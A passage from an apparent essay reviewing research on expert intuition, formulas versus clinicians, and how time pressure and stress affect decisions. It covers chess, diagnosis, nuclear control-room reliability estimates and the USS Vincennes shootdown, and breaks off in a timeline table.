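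Hoops, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How good is our diagnostic intuition?*, did measure accuracy. When staff in a children's intensive care unit ordered a blood culture for a possible infection, each was asked to predict the result. The unit sent 135 cultures, of which 20 grew bacteria or yeast, and the staff made 398 predictions:

| | Culture positive | Culture negative | Share of predictions correct |
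|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicted positive** | 41 | 107 | 28% |
| **Predicted negative** | 9 | 241 | 96% |

The staff caught 82 percent of the positive results (41 of 50), but nearly three in four of their positive predictions were false alarms. Overall, they were right 71 percent of the time. Always predicting "negative" would have been right 87 percent of the time but missed every infection. Whether the staff did well therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Their positive predictions were reliable enough to justify drawing blood, though perhaps not starting a risky treatment.

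Nurses, junior doctors and senior doctors did not differ significantly, but the groups were small. All of them could see the child's vital signs and recent laboratory results, so the study did not test what nurses notice before any other evidence exists. The results do suggest that anecdotes about nurses who knew early that something was wrong leave out many nurses whose worry was unfounded.

### Formulas against clinicians

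Meehl's 1954 review, in which simple formulas beat human judges almost every time, included a study of parole by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of crime and sentence length, and counted how many favored success on parole. When two prison psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the count. The psychiatrists could also set difficult cases aside as doubtful.

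In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by looking at 861 sets of scores from a personality test with 11 scales. For each psychologist, he calculated the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that person's ratings. He did not use the correct diagnoses to build these formulas, yet 25 of the 29 were more accurate than the psychologists whose ratings they were based on.

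The lens model, a standard way of analyzing judgments, explains how a copy can beat the original. It splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Rₑ measures how predictable the task is, meaning how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth. Rₛ measures how closely a weighted sum reproduces the judge's ratings. G is the agreement between those two sums. C reflects useful knowledge the judge has that a weighted sum leaves out, such as a telling combination of scores.

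For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first part of the equation comes to 0.24 and the second to 0.05, for a total of 0.29 (Goldberg's figure, an average over all the psychologists, was 0.28). The formula applies the same weights every time, so Rₛ becomes 1, the second part becomes zero, and accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. What the psychologists knew and the formula missed added 0.05 to their accuracy, but they lost 0.07 by applying their own weights inconsistently, whether because of tiredness, boredom, distraction or something else.

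The gain was small, and averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists did better, at 0.35. A rule that added three of the scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, ahead of the best psychologist at 0.39. Dawes (1972) reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that linear formulas with random weights beat real judges. If so, most of the benefit comes from picking sensible cues and using them the same way each time.

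*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared formulas with clinicians in predicting human health and behavior. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians in 8, and the two were roughly tied in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. The outcomes they predicted better included college grades, throat infections and the length of psychiatric hospital stays.

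Time pressure doesn't explain why formulas predicted better than people in these studies. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the human method as informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion among colleagues. More time to think may therefore not help people much where cues are weak.

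Kahneman and Klein conclude that formulas have a clear advantage over human judgment in two opposite conditions. One is very low validity, where the cues are so weak that people have trouble finding them and use them inconsistently. If the best available cue points the right way 60 percent of the time, a formula that always follows it is right equally often. A person who follows it in three cases out of four, and goes against it in the fourth because the case feels different, is right 55 percent of the time (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40).

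The other is very high validity, where people know exactly what to do and occasionally fail to do it. If an airport train makes 1,000 stops a day, a driver whose attention lapses once in 1,000 stops will make a mistake every day, while an automatic system that fails once in 100,000 stops will make one about every three months.

Between these extremes, experts can learn cues that no one has yet put into a formula, and a formula may not be available. To build one, someone has to know which variables matter, measure the outcome and collect enough similar cases, and conditions must stay stable enough that the formula doesn't go out of date. Bank lending meets these requirements, and formulas now make most lending decisions, faster and more fairly than loan officers did. There were too few fires like the one at the oil pumping station to build a formula from, and too few for the local crews to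 learn from. An AI incident of a new kind would leave people in the same position. People still have to supervise the formulas that work, and they tend to grow less vigilant when a machine makes the decisions.

### Whether experts know when they don't know

Kahneman and Klein see some truth in the idea that true experts know the limits of their knowledge, in fields with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Structural engineers and weather forecasters often refuse to answer questions outside their specialty. But non-experts don't recognize when they lack knowledge, so a listener can't use confidence to tell them from experts.

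A well-known puzzle shows how convincing a wrong intuition can be. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked the price of the ball, almost everyone thinks of 10 cents, but that would make the total $1.20. The answer is 5 cents. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong, as did about 90 percent at somewhat less selective universities, even though checking takes a few seconds.

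People's confidence in a judgment depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, even when that evidence is weak or redundant. If three alarms rely on the same broken sensor, they will all agree, and an operator who doesn't know they share it will feel more confident than if only one had sounded.

Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90 percent confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70 percent of the time. Meteorologists are an exception. In a 1977 study, when they gave a 90 percent chance of rain, it rained 90 percent of the time. They make a numerical forecast every day and find out within a day whether it rained. Experienced bridge players are similarly accurate about their chances. So confidence can be informative, but only in people who have had the chance to learn how often they are right when they feel confident. To identify these people, we have to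 check their records, which Kahneman and Klein also recommend.

Experts are better at noticing that a situation is odd than at judging whether their own hunches are sound. The fire captain who ordered his crew out before the floor collapsed could tell that something was wrong without knowing what. Some physicians realize that a case fits no familiar disease and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Both compare the situation with patterns learned from experience. To judge whether a hunch is sound, they would have to know where it came from, which people can't observe in their own minds. A hunch based on 20 years of fires feels the same as one based on a superficial resemblance.

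The evidence that experts are good at noticing anomalies consists mostly of stories about times when they did. Nobody in those studies counted the anomalies that experts missed, and the crews at the West, Texas, fertilizer depot apparently noticed nothing odd until it was too late. An experienced person's sense that something is off is a good reason to stop and look again, but the lack of that feeling is much weaker evidence that all is well, especially somewhere the person has never worked.

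### What the two traditions still dispute

Part of the disagreement is about standards. Researchers in naturalistic decision making usually compare a professional with the best people in the field, while those in the heuristics-and-biases tradition prefer a comparison with a formula that makes the best use of the same information. A clinician can easily do better than novices but worse than the formula, which gives both sides evidence for their view.

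Kahneman and Klein also have different hunches about how often professional intuition fails. When an organization resists using a formula, Kahneman tends to see an obstacle to overcome, while Klein sees a reason to doubt the formula. They describe their sharpest differences as emotional. Kahneman enjoys seeing overconfident experts exposed, and Klein still strongly dislikes the word "bias".

Their shared account is hard to test because, whenever experts do badly, one can say afterward that the environment must have been unpredictable. The theory can then explain any result without having predicted it. Tetlock's result, for instance, was not obvious beforehand. The lens model partly solves this problem, because Rₑ measures how predictable a task is independently of how well experts do at it. But calculating Rₑ requires records of past cases, and it will miss cues that nobody recorded.

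Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed, yet they often ignored important statistics and put too much weight on a player's looks. Their feedback was slow, since a scout waits years to see how a teenager turns out, but the example still suggests that someone can have a long career in a fairly predictable field and learn the wrong cues.

Later work has strengthened the case for formulas in some respects. In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) combined 31 studies and corrected for measurement error and similar flaws. They found that replacing judges with formulas based on their own judgments helped more than earlier reviews had suggested. They excluded studies in which judges received feedback as they went along, reasoning that professionals seldom get it, so we can infer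 little from their result about people who do.

Hospitals have started to combine the two approaches by applying a consistent formula to what nurses notice. Many use early warning scores, which add up a patient's vital signs. But *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* explains that patients still die after staff or relatives notice a change in appearance or behavior that the score leaves out. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) notes that warning systems often let a nurse's worry trigger extra care even when the other measurements look normal, although it isn't always clear what counts as worry. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* (Zhao, Zhao and Liu, 2024) discusses one attempt to define it, in which nurses rate nine signs, including gaze, skin color and facial expression, from 0 to 2 and add up the points. *The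 Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* describes software that searches records for signs that nurses are checking on a patient more closely than usual, and uses them to predict that the patient is in danger.

Kahneman and Klein also agree on the premortem, a method Klein devised for finding flaws in a plan before anyone carries it out. The team describes the plan, then imagines that it has already failed disastrously. Everyone spends two minutes writing down the reasons for the failure, and a facilitator collects them from each person, starting with the leader. The method draws on research suggesting that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain than when asked what might go wrong. It also makes it acceptable to voice doubts that people tend to keep to themselves once an organization has committed to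 a plan. Kahneman likes the method because it reduces overconfidence, and Klein likes that it relies on what experienced people know.

Neither of them offers it for use during an emergency. If six people write for two minutes and then take a minute each to give their reasons, the exercise lasts eight minutes, longer than the hospital manager had even with the faster alarm. Teams would need to do it beforehand, while writing the emergency plan.

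## What accuracy is lost when a decision is hurried

Even an expert with valid cues and years of good feedback may decide less accurately when hurried. The size of the loss is hard to measure because people spend longer on hard problems, and they make more mistakes on those problems however much time they have. A researcher who only compares fast decisions with slow ones may therefore conclude that haste improves judgment.

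### Adding up evidence

In a common laboratory task, a volunteer watches dots on a screen and has to say whether a group of them is drifting left or right while the rest move at random. The random dots can be misleading for a moment, so one glance isn't enough. Looking longer averages out this noise.

Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, analyze the standard account of such choices, the drift diffusion model. In this model, the volunteer keeps a running total of evidence. It starts at zero, rises with evidence for "right" and falls with evidence for "left". The volunteer answers "right" when the total reaches +a and "left" when it reaches −a. On average the total moves toward the correct answer at a speed v, called the drift. Noise of size s pushes it about and sometimes carries it to the wrong threshold first. Two formulas follow:

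error rate = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2av ÷ s²))

mean decision time = (a ÷ v) × tanh(av ÷ s²)

Here tanh is a function that climbs from 0 toward 1 as the number in the brackets grows. The time covers only the decision itself, without the time it takes to see the dots and press a key. With s = 1, the formulas give:

| | Drift (v) | Threshold (a) | Errors | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary person, usual care** | 1 | 1 | 12% | 0.76 |
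| **Ordinary person, hurried** | 1 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 |
| **Ordinary person, extra careful** | 1 | 2 | 2% | 1.93 |
| **Expert, hurried** | 2 | 0.5 | 12% | 0.19 |
| **Expert, usual care** | 2 | 1 | 2% | 0.48 |

A hurried person lowers the threshold of evidence needed to decide. Halving that threshold cuts the average decision time by about 70 percent but more than doubles the errors. Taking more care brings diminishing returns. Going from hurried to usual care takes 0.53 more time units and prevents 15 errors per 100 decisions, while going from usual to extra care takes another 1.17 units and prevents only 10 more.

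If expertise means getting more information from the same cues, it corresponds to a higher drift. An expert with twice the drift can match an ordinary person's usual accuracy in a quarter of the time, which is one way to understand how a fire commander can decide well in under a minute. But hurrying still makes the expert less accurate, raising the error rate from 2 percent to 12 percent.

When the cues carry no information, the drift is zero and the error rate is 50 percent wherever the person sets the threshold. Extra time then does not improve accuracy, which fits the poor record of long-range political forecasters, who had plenty of time to think.

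Both formulas assume that people choose when to stop, but in an emergency they often can't. If the volunteer has to answer at a fixed time T, the error rate is Φ(−v√T ÷ s), where Φ is the share of a bell curve lying below the value in brackets. With v and s equal to 1 and T equal to 0.76, the error rate is 19 percent, compared with 12 percent for someone who takes the same time on average but chooses when to answer. That person makes fewer errors because they can stop early when the evidence is clear and keep looking when it isn't. An outside deadline therefore reduces accuracy even if it allows as much time as people usually take.

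Bogacz and colleagues show that no other procedure reaches a given accuracy faster in this kind of task. But the task is simple, with two possible answers, both known in advance, and evidence that arrives at a steady rate. A fire commander has to think of the options and may learn the most important fact last, while the fire grows. Nobody can assign a value to v for a burning building, so the percentages illustrate the trade-off and don't predict how often commanders err.

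### Chess players against the clock

Chess is closer to a command decision because players have to find their own options. A computer can also score every move. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) studied tournaments of blitz, in which the whole game takes five minutes. This is less than 5 percent of the normal time, so players can calculate very little. Yet their blitz results accounted for up to 81 percent of the variance in their ratings, a correlation of 0.9. Burns concluded that fast processes such as recognition explain much of the difference between strong and weak players, though he did not doubt that calculation matters.

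The 81 percent figure reflects how players perform relative to one another, so it could be high even if everyone plays much worse in blitz. If the short clock harmed all the players equally, their ranking would stay the same and the figure would be 100 percent.

Van Harreveld and colleagues (2007) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*. In games on an online server and in world championship matches, differences in rating predicted the winner less well as time limits got tighter. They inferred that strong players rely on slow thinking at least as much as weak ones do. The two findings are compatible, since blitz can change the ranking of players somewhat while leaving it mostly the same. Neither finding shows how much worse the moves become.

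Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, estimated the loss by studying a top grandmaster who played about six other grandmasters at once, and so had little time for each move. He performed only slightly below his usual rating. This is impressive evidence for recognition, but it comes from one exceptional player. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst later compared grandmasters' errors in faster and slower games and argued that calculating ahead matters more than Gobet and Simon had claimed. Gobet (2003), in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, replied that the same data fitted his own theory. Both theories include recognition and calculation, so a modest rise in errors can't easily show which is right.

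*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) used a chess engine to check more than 80,000 moves by players of grandmaster strength, who had at least two hours each per game. The players' faster moves were better: each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a drop of 2.3 percentage points in the chance of finding the engine's best move. The drop was still 1.6 points after allowing for the complexity of the position, the gap between the best and second-best moves, and the time left.

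Grandmasters' quicker moves tend to be better, but it would be a mistake to tell them to speed up. A player who sees the right move plays it, and one who is still thinking after ten minutes is probably stuck. Sunde and colleagues note that a version of the drift diffusion model predicts this pattern if people don't know beforehand how clear the evidence will be. They decide the clear cases early and mostly correctly, and take longer over the unclear ones. Among moves that took equally long, those made with more time left on the clock were slightly better, by about 2 percentage points for every extra half hour. Sunde and colleagues suggest that players with more time left may feel less stress or have less on their minds.

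Accuracy losses are much larger when the clock has nearly run out. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) examined online games, most of them much faster than the grandmasters' games and many between amateurs. When players had more than half their time left, their moves were on average 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) worse than the engine's choice. When they had less than 5 percent left, the average loss was 136 centipawns, and they took 1.2 seconds per move.

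Players in time trouble also tend to face different positions from players who aren't, so this comparison mixes the effect of the clock with the effect of the position. To separate the two, Dziwniel and Lu used a program trained to imitate human moves, including mistakes. Given the real clock, it blundered in 11.4 percent of the positions where players had almost no time left, close to the human rate of 11.6 percent. Given a comfortable clock in the same positions, it blundered in 9.0 percent. By this estimate, lack of time caused only about a fifth of the blunders in time trouble. The estimate depends on how well the program predicts what the same players would have done with more time, which nobody can observe directly.

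Another way to separate the two is to ask the same person for a quick answer and then a considered one. Moxley and colleagues did this in 2012 with chess problems that had a clear best move. Both experts and weaker players improved on their first idea, on easy and hard problems. In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026), 92 club and tournament players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list others, and four more minutes to settle on the best. They stayed with their first move 37 percent of the time.

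In Raab and colleagues' study, expert ratings averaged 2.32 for chess players' intuitive moves and 2.93 for their deliberate ones, and the engine's evaluations improved too. These averages suggest that deliberation helped, although Raab and colleagues conclude that the intuitive choices were no worse. The gain in expert ratings was larger in tactical positions, where a player has to spot a concrete threat or opportunity (2.22 to 3.11), than in strategic ones, which allow for longer-term plans (2.41 to 2.75). The study set out to repeat an earlier experiment with the same positions, in which grandmasters played equally well with and without time pressure, while weaker players did better with more time. That experiment had only 34 participants, so it could easily have missed a small benefit to the grandmasters.

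Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, separate three influences on error: the person's skill, the time available and the difficulty of the decision. Much of the disagreement about experts comes from studies that vary one of these without holding the others constant. A grandmaster who sees the best move at once gains nothing from more time, but may gain a lot when the obvious move loses to a reply several moves later. Extra time is most useful when people have something left to check and know how to check it.

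### Quick and slow diagnosis

In *The Relationship Between Response Time and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2012), Sherbino and colleagues found that junior doctors who diagnosed written cases faster also tended to be more accurate. As in chess, this may only mean that people answer quickly when they know the answer.

In a controlled trial, *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues told some junior doctors to work quickly and others to be careful and thorough. The careful group took longer but was no more accurate. But in *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?* (2016), ALQahtani and colleagues told some doctors, as they worked through the cases, that they were running behind schedule, and these doctors made more mistakes than the others.

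The two trials hurried doctors in different ways. In the first, doctors were told to be quick but could still linger over a puzzling case, much as the volunteer could decide when to stop watching the dots. In the second, doctors were told repeatedly that they were late, which may have led them to cut short the very cases that needed more time. The messages may also have caused stress, which itself affects judgment. Emergencies are more like the second trial, so the first offers little reassurance about them.

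More time also does little to help someone who lacks the relevant knowledge. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, 2015) describes an experiment in which family physicians diagnosed three difficult cases. Some answered immediately, some after a few minutes of a distracting memory task, and some after thinking for as long as they liked. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups and was low for all three cases, at 18, 21 and 42 percent. Perhaps many of the physicians did not know enough about these diseases for further thought to help, though a small study could also have missed a real benefit.

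The distracting task tested a popular idea, that people make better complex decisions if they stop thinking about them and let the unconscious mind work. When Vadillo and colleagues combined the four studies of clinicians and medical students, they found no overall benefit. Experienced clinicians did slightly worse after distraction, although the difference could have been due to chance. A commander with a few spare minutes therefore has no good reason to turn to another task in the hope that the answer will come.

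Outside expert work, reflection seems to help a little. *Thinking Styles and Decision Making* (Phillips, Fletcher and colleagues, 2016) combined results from 17,704 people with an average age of 25. Those who described themselves as reflective or otherwise tended to think things through performed slightly better on decision tasks, with a correlation of 0.11, and time pressure weakened the link. The correlation accounts for only about 1 percent of the differences in performance between people. It also concerns their general habits, so it doesn't measure how much a given person would gain from another minute.

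### Hurry and the appetite for risk

A chess move or a diagnosis can be right or wrong. Emergency decisions, such as whether to send a crew into an unstable building, often also depend on how much risk to accept. If time pressure made people bolder or more timid, they might choose differently even if they understood the situation perfectly.

*How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024) combined 213 results from 83 papers, with more than 65,000 participants. According to its abstract, people took less risk under time pressure in 61.5 percent of the results and more in 38.5 percent, but a summary for consumer researchers reverses these figures. The results are too divided in either version to support a general rule that hurried people take more risks.

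Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up the experiments. Time pressure pushed people further toward risk in studies that compared it with no time limit than in those that compared a tight limit with a looser one. It pushed them toward caution when they read a description of the odds rather than learning them by trial and error, and when the choice was about losses. Kocher and colleagues, in *Tempus Fugit*, likewise found that hurried volunteers became more cautious about losses, while their attitude to gains did not change.

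Hurried people also choose less consistently, which can look like a change in their attitude to risk. Suppose someone picks the safe option 80 percent of the time when unhurried, and time pressure turns three in ten of their choices into coin flips. They now pick the safe option 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71 percent of the time. They take the risky option in 29 percent of cases instead of 20, even though their taste for risk hasn't grown. For the same reason, someone who usually preferred the risky option would seem to have become more cautious.

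These experiments mostly ask people about gambles, money or purchases. The results are weak evidence about what fire commanders do, because commanders risk other people's lives and have training and rules about when to take that risk.

### Putting numbers on control-room crews

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants need an actual figure for the chance that a crew won't work out what is wrong in time. Many get it from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the NRC. The handbook includes a curve for a control-room crew diagnosing a single abnormal event:

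| Time available for diagnosis | Chance that the crew fails |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0001 |
| 1,500 minutes (about a day) | 0.00001 |

On this curve, extra time prevents the most failures early on. Going from 10 minutes to 20 prevents 9 failures in 100 emergencies, while going from 30 to 60 prevents about 9 in 10,000. The hospital manager who had one minute to judge an alarm would be at the top of the curve, where failure is most likely. Even with the faster alarm and 4.5 minutes, a trained crew in a room full of instruments would fail well over one time in ten.

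SPAR-H, a simpler method that the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, starts from a 1 in 100 chance of a wrong diagnosis and multiplies it according to the time available:

| Time available | Multiplier | Chance of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough | none (failure is certain) | 1 |
| Barely enough, about two-thirds of the usual time | 10 | 0.1 |
| The usual time | 1 | 0.01 |
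| Up to twice the usual time, and over 30 minutes | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| More than twice the usual time, and over 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Unlike the THERP curve, these multipliers depend on how long the problem usually takes, so 20 minutes may be ample for one event and too little for another. Other multipliers cover factors such as stress, training and the quality of procedures.

Nobody has observed enough real accidents to measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and the neat powers of ten in both tables are a sign that the figures rely heavily on judgment. Kancev and Hausherr, who work at the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland, note in *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation* (2025) that THERP rests on expert judgment and sparse data, most of it from the 1960s and from outside the nuclear industry. They also think predicting diagnosis errors mainly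 from time is an oversimplification, because the curve doesn't explain why a crew would get the diagnosis wrong.

A rival method, HCR/ORE, starts from the response times of crews in simulators. Analysts estimate the median time, T½, by which half of all crews would have responded, and assume that the rest follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

chance of no response by time t = 1 − Φ(ln(t ÷ T½) ÷ σ)

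Here σ measures how much crews' response times vary. If T½ is 5 minutes and σ is 0.7, then 16 percent of crews have still not responded after 10 minutes and about 2 percent after 20. Analysts adjust T½ for experience, stress and the quality of the displays. In a serious emergency, a task that normally takes 5 minutes would take an inexperienced crew with poor displays 5 × 1.44 × 1.78 × 1.44 = 18.5 minutes. A highly experienced crew with excellent displays would need 5 × 0.78 × 0.78 × 1.44 = 4.4 minutes in the same emergency.

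The simulator data are an advantage, but the experiments behind the method are not public, and analysts often have to substitute operators' estimates for measurements. The method also covers only crews that respond too late, not those that confidently do the wrong thing. In effect, it assumes that any crew would reach the right diagnosis given enough time. The physicians got most of their difficult cases wrong however long they thought, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

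Kancev and Hausherr tested how much the choice of method matters. For 25 emergency actions at their plant, they replaced the THERP diagnosis figures with ones from HCR/ORE but kept the same figures for carrying out the actions. The estimated chance of failure at one action rose from 0.0045 to 0.053, about twelvefold. At another it fell from 0.014 to 0.0034. The estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core dropped by about a third, although nothing about the plant or its crews had changed.

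A newer method, IDHEAS, is meant to reduce differences between analysts and draws on psychological research on why people make mistakes. But a panel of experts still estimated its error probabilities, as the NRC explains. These methods are useful for finding actions for which a crew has dangerously little time, but they are much less reliable for forecasting how often crews will fail.

Some countries avoid depending on such estimates for the first half hour of an accident. Germany's 30-minute rule, for example, requires automatic systems to keep a nuclear reactor safe for that long without the operators' help, in any accident the plant must be designed to withstand. The crew may act sooner, but the designers can't count on that when they show that the plant is safe.

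Thirty minutes is a cautious convention, and no experiment has shown that crews become reliable at that point. The THERP curve gives a low probability of failure at 30 minutes, 1 in 1,000, but this is hardly independent support, since the curve also reflects engineers' judgment of how long a crew needs. The rule is sensible even if the true figure is 20 minutes or 40, because it gives the crew time to think. However, it works only for accidents that the designers foresaw well enough to automate the response. The curves also describe trained crews with alarms and written procedures, so they offer little guidance on how long people would need in an emergency that nobody had planned for.

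## What stress does to attention and judgment

SPAR-H has separate multipliers for time and stress, which makes sense because time pressure and stress can each occur without the other. A chess player with ten seconds left in a friendly game is short of time but in no danger, while someone waiting overnight for a biopsy result has hours to think but may be terrified. Acute stress is a temporary response of body and mind to a situation that a person sees as threatening or too much to cope with.

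Fear and lack of time usually occur together in emergencies, so when a commander makes a mistake, it is hard to tell which one caused it.

### From appraisal to hormones

Stress begins with an appraisal of the situation. If two people face the same fire, the one who thinks they can cope will react less strongly. *Association of Exercise with Inhibitory Control and Prefrontal Brain Activity* notes that levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rise most when people have to perform, lack control and feel that others are judging them. Researchers create these conditions with the Trier Social Stress Test, in which volunteers give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of a critical audience.

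*Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function* (2026) describes two waves in the body's response to stress. In the first, nerves act on the adrenal glands, which release adrenaline and noradrenaline within seconds. The heart beats faster and the muscles tense. In the second, the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, starts a chain of hormonal signals that ends with the release of cortisol. Cortisol usually peaks 20 to 30 minutes after the stress begins, so someone who was calm before a five-minute emergency must decide before most of the cortisol arrives.

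Both waves affect the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead. It supports working memory (holding information in mind and using it), cognitive flexibility (switching between tasks or rules) and inhibition (holding back a response or ignoring a distraction). A commander needs all three to keep track of several threats and drop a mistaken idea about one of them.

### How large the effects are

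Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that stress impaired working memory by about 0.2 standard deviations and cognitive flexibility by about 0.3. An average person under stress would therefore do better than about 42 percent of unstressed people on a test of working memory and about 38 percent on a test of flexibility, compared with 50 percent for an average unstressed person. These losses are modest, but the experiments used stressors such as a critical audience, which is a mild threat compared with gunfire.

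The results for inhibition were mixed, and they depend on how the tests are categorized. Shields and colleagues found that stressed people were worse at ignoring distractions but better at stopping themselves from making an automatic response. Dang (2017) objected in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* that they had put several tests in the wrong category. For example, they counted repeating a list in order as a test of inhibition, but Dang thought it measured working memory. Shields (2017) replied in *Response* that the categories followed earlier research.

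Individual experiments have also produced conflicting results on cognitive flexibility. *Acute Stress Attenuates Cognitive Flexibility in Males Only* (2018) reports that stress reduced flexibility in men but not in women, while *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching that is not modulated* (2023) reports a brief improvement. Older adults may react differently. In pooled experiments, stress had no clear effect on their executive functions (0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.31 to 0.46).

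Cortisol explains only part of how stress affects attention and judgment. *Does cortisol influence core executive functions?* (Shields, Bonner and Moons, 2015) combined experiments in which researchers gave people the hormone directly. Cortisol at first impaired working memory and helped people hold back responses, but both effects later reversed. It did not change how well people switched between tasks, so the loss of flexibility under stress probably has another cause.

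Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand (2016) combined 32 sets of results on decisions under uncertainty. Stressed people chose 0.26 standard deviations worse on tasks where chasing rewards and taking risks was a bad strategy, but no worse on other tasks (0.01). *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* gives two possible reasons: stress may make immediate rewards more attractive, or people may decide without considering all the options.

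Textbooks often summarize the effects of stress with an inverted-U curve, on which people perform best at moderate arousal. The curve goes back to 1908, when Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose between two boxes and gave them electric shocks for mistakes. On harder versions of the task, the mice learned fastest with medium shocks. On the easiest, they learned faster as the shocks got stronger. The experiment tested how mice learn from punishment, which is very different from how a trained person performs in an emergency.

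The curve also represents performance as a single quantity, although stress can impair one ability while leaving another unchanged or even improving it. Unless someone specifies the best level of arousal in advance, the curve fits almost any result, because a crew's poor performance can be attributed to either too much stress or too little.

### Narrowed attention and early choices

A more useful idea is that stressed people attend to fewer cues. In 1971 Gershon Weltman and colleagues put volunteers in a chamber and led them to believe that the pressure was rising as it would on a deep dive, though it never changed. The volunteers did their main task as well as a comparison group but missed more of the faint lights at the edge of their vision. This narrowing helps if only the main task matters but is dangerous if the important cue is somewhere else.

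Stress can also make people choose too soon. Giora Keinan (1987) gave 101 students multiple-choice problems on a computer that recorded which answers they looked at. The students who expected electric shocks more often answered before they had seen all the options, and they scanned the options less systematically. It made no difference whether they believed they could prevent the shocks by doing well. There was no time limit, so hurry can't explain the result.

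Experts who act on recognition also skip options, but Keinan's students had no familiar pattern to guide them. For an expert, the greater danger is probably failing to look for cues that contradict the first impression.

In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (2012), Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans showed 36 police officers videos of suspects who suddenly appeared and either fired a gun or surrendered without one. In half the trials, a cannon could fire small plastic bullets at the officers. Under this threat, the officers shot more of the surrendering suspects, and their aim was worse. They also responded faster to armed suspects, so they may have traded some accuracy for speed. Their eye movements stayed much the same. The researchers concluded that anxious officers looked in the right place but relied more on what they expected to see.

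### Seven minutes on the USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes almost second by second.

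The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran and Iraq were at war, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. Intelligence reports warned of trouble over the July 4 weekend. A year earlier, the captain of USS Stark had held his fire at an approaching Iraqi aircraft, which then hit his ship with missiles and killed members of his crew.

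At 9:45 that morning, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The ship closed in and opened fire on the boats at 10:13. Four minutes later the airliner took off, 27 minutes behind schedule, and flew toward the ship.

| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10:17** | 47 | Just after takeoff | Labeled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
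| **10:20** | 34 | 6,160 | Reported an F-14 |
| **10:21** | 29 | 7,000 | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| **10:22** | 20 | 10,000 | Held fire, on the captain's decision |
| **10:23** | 16 | 11,230 | Soon afterward, began telling the captain it was descending |
| **10:24** | 12 | 12,370 | Fired two missiles, which hit at 13,500 feet |

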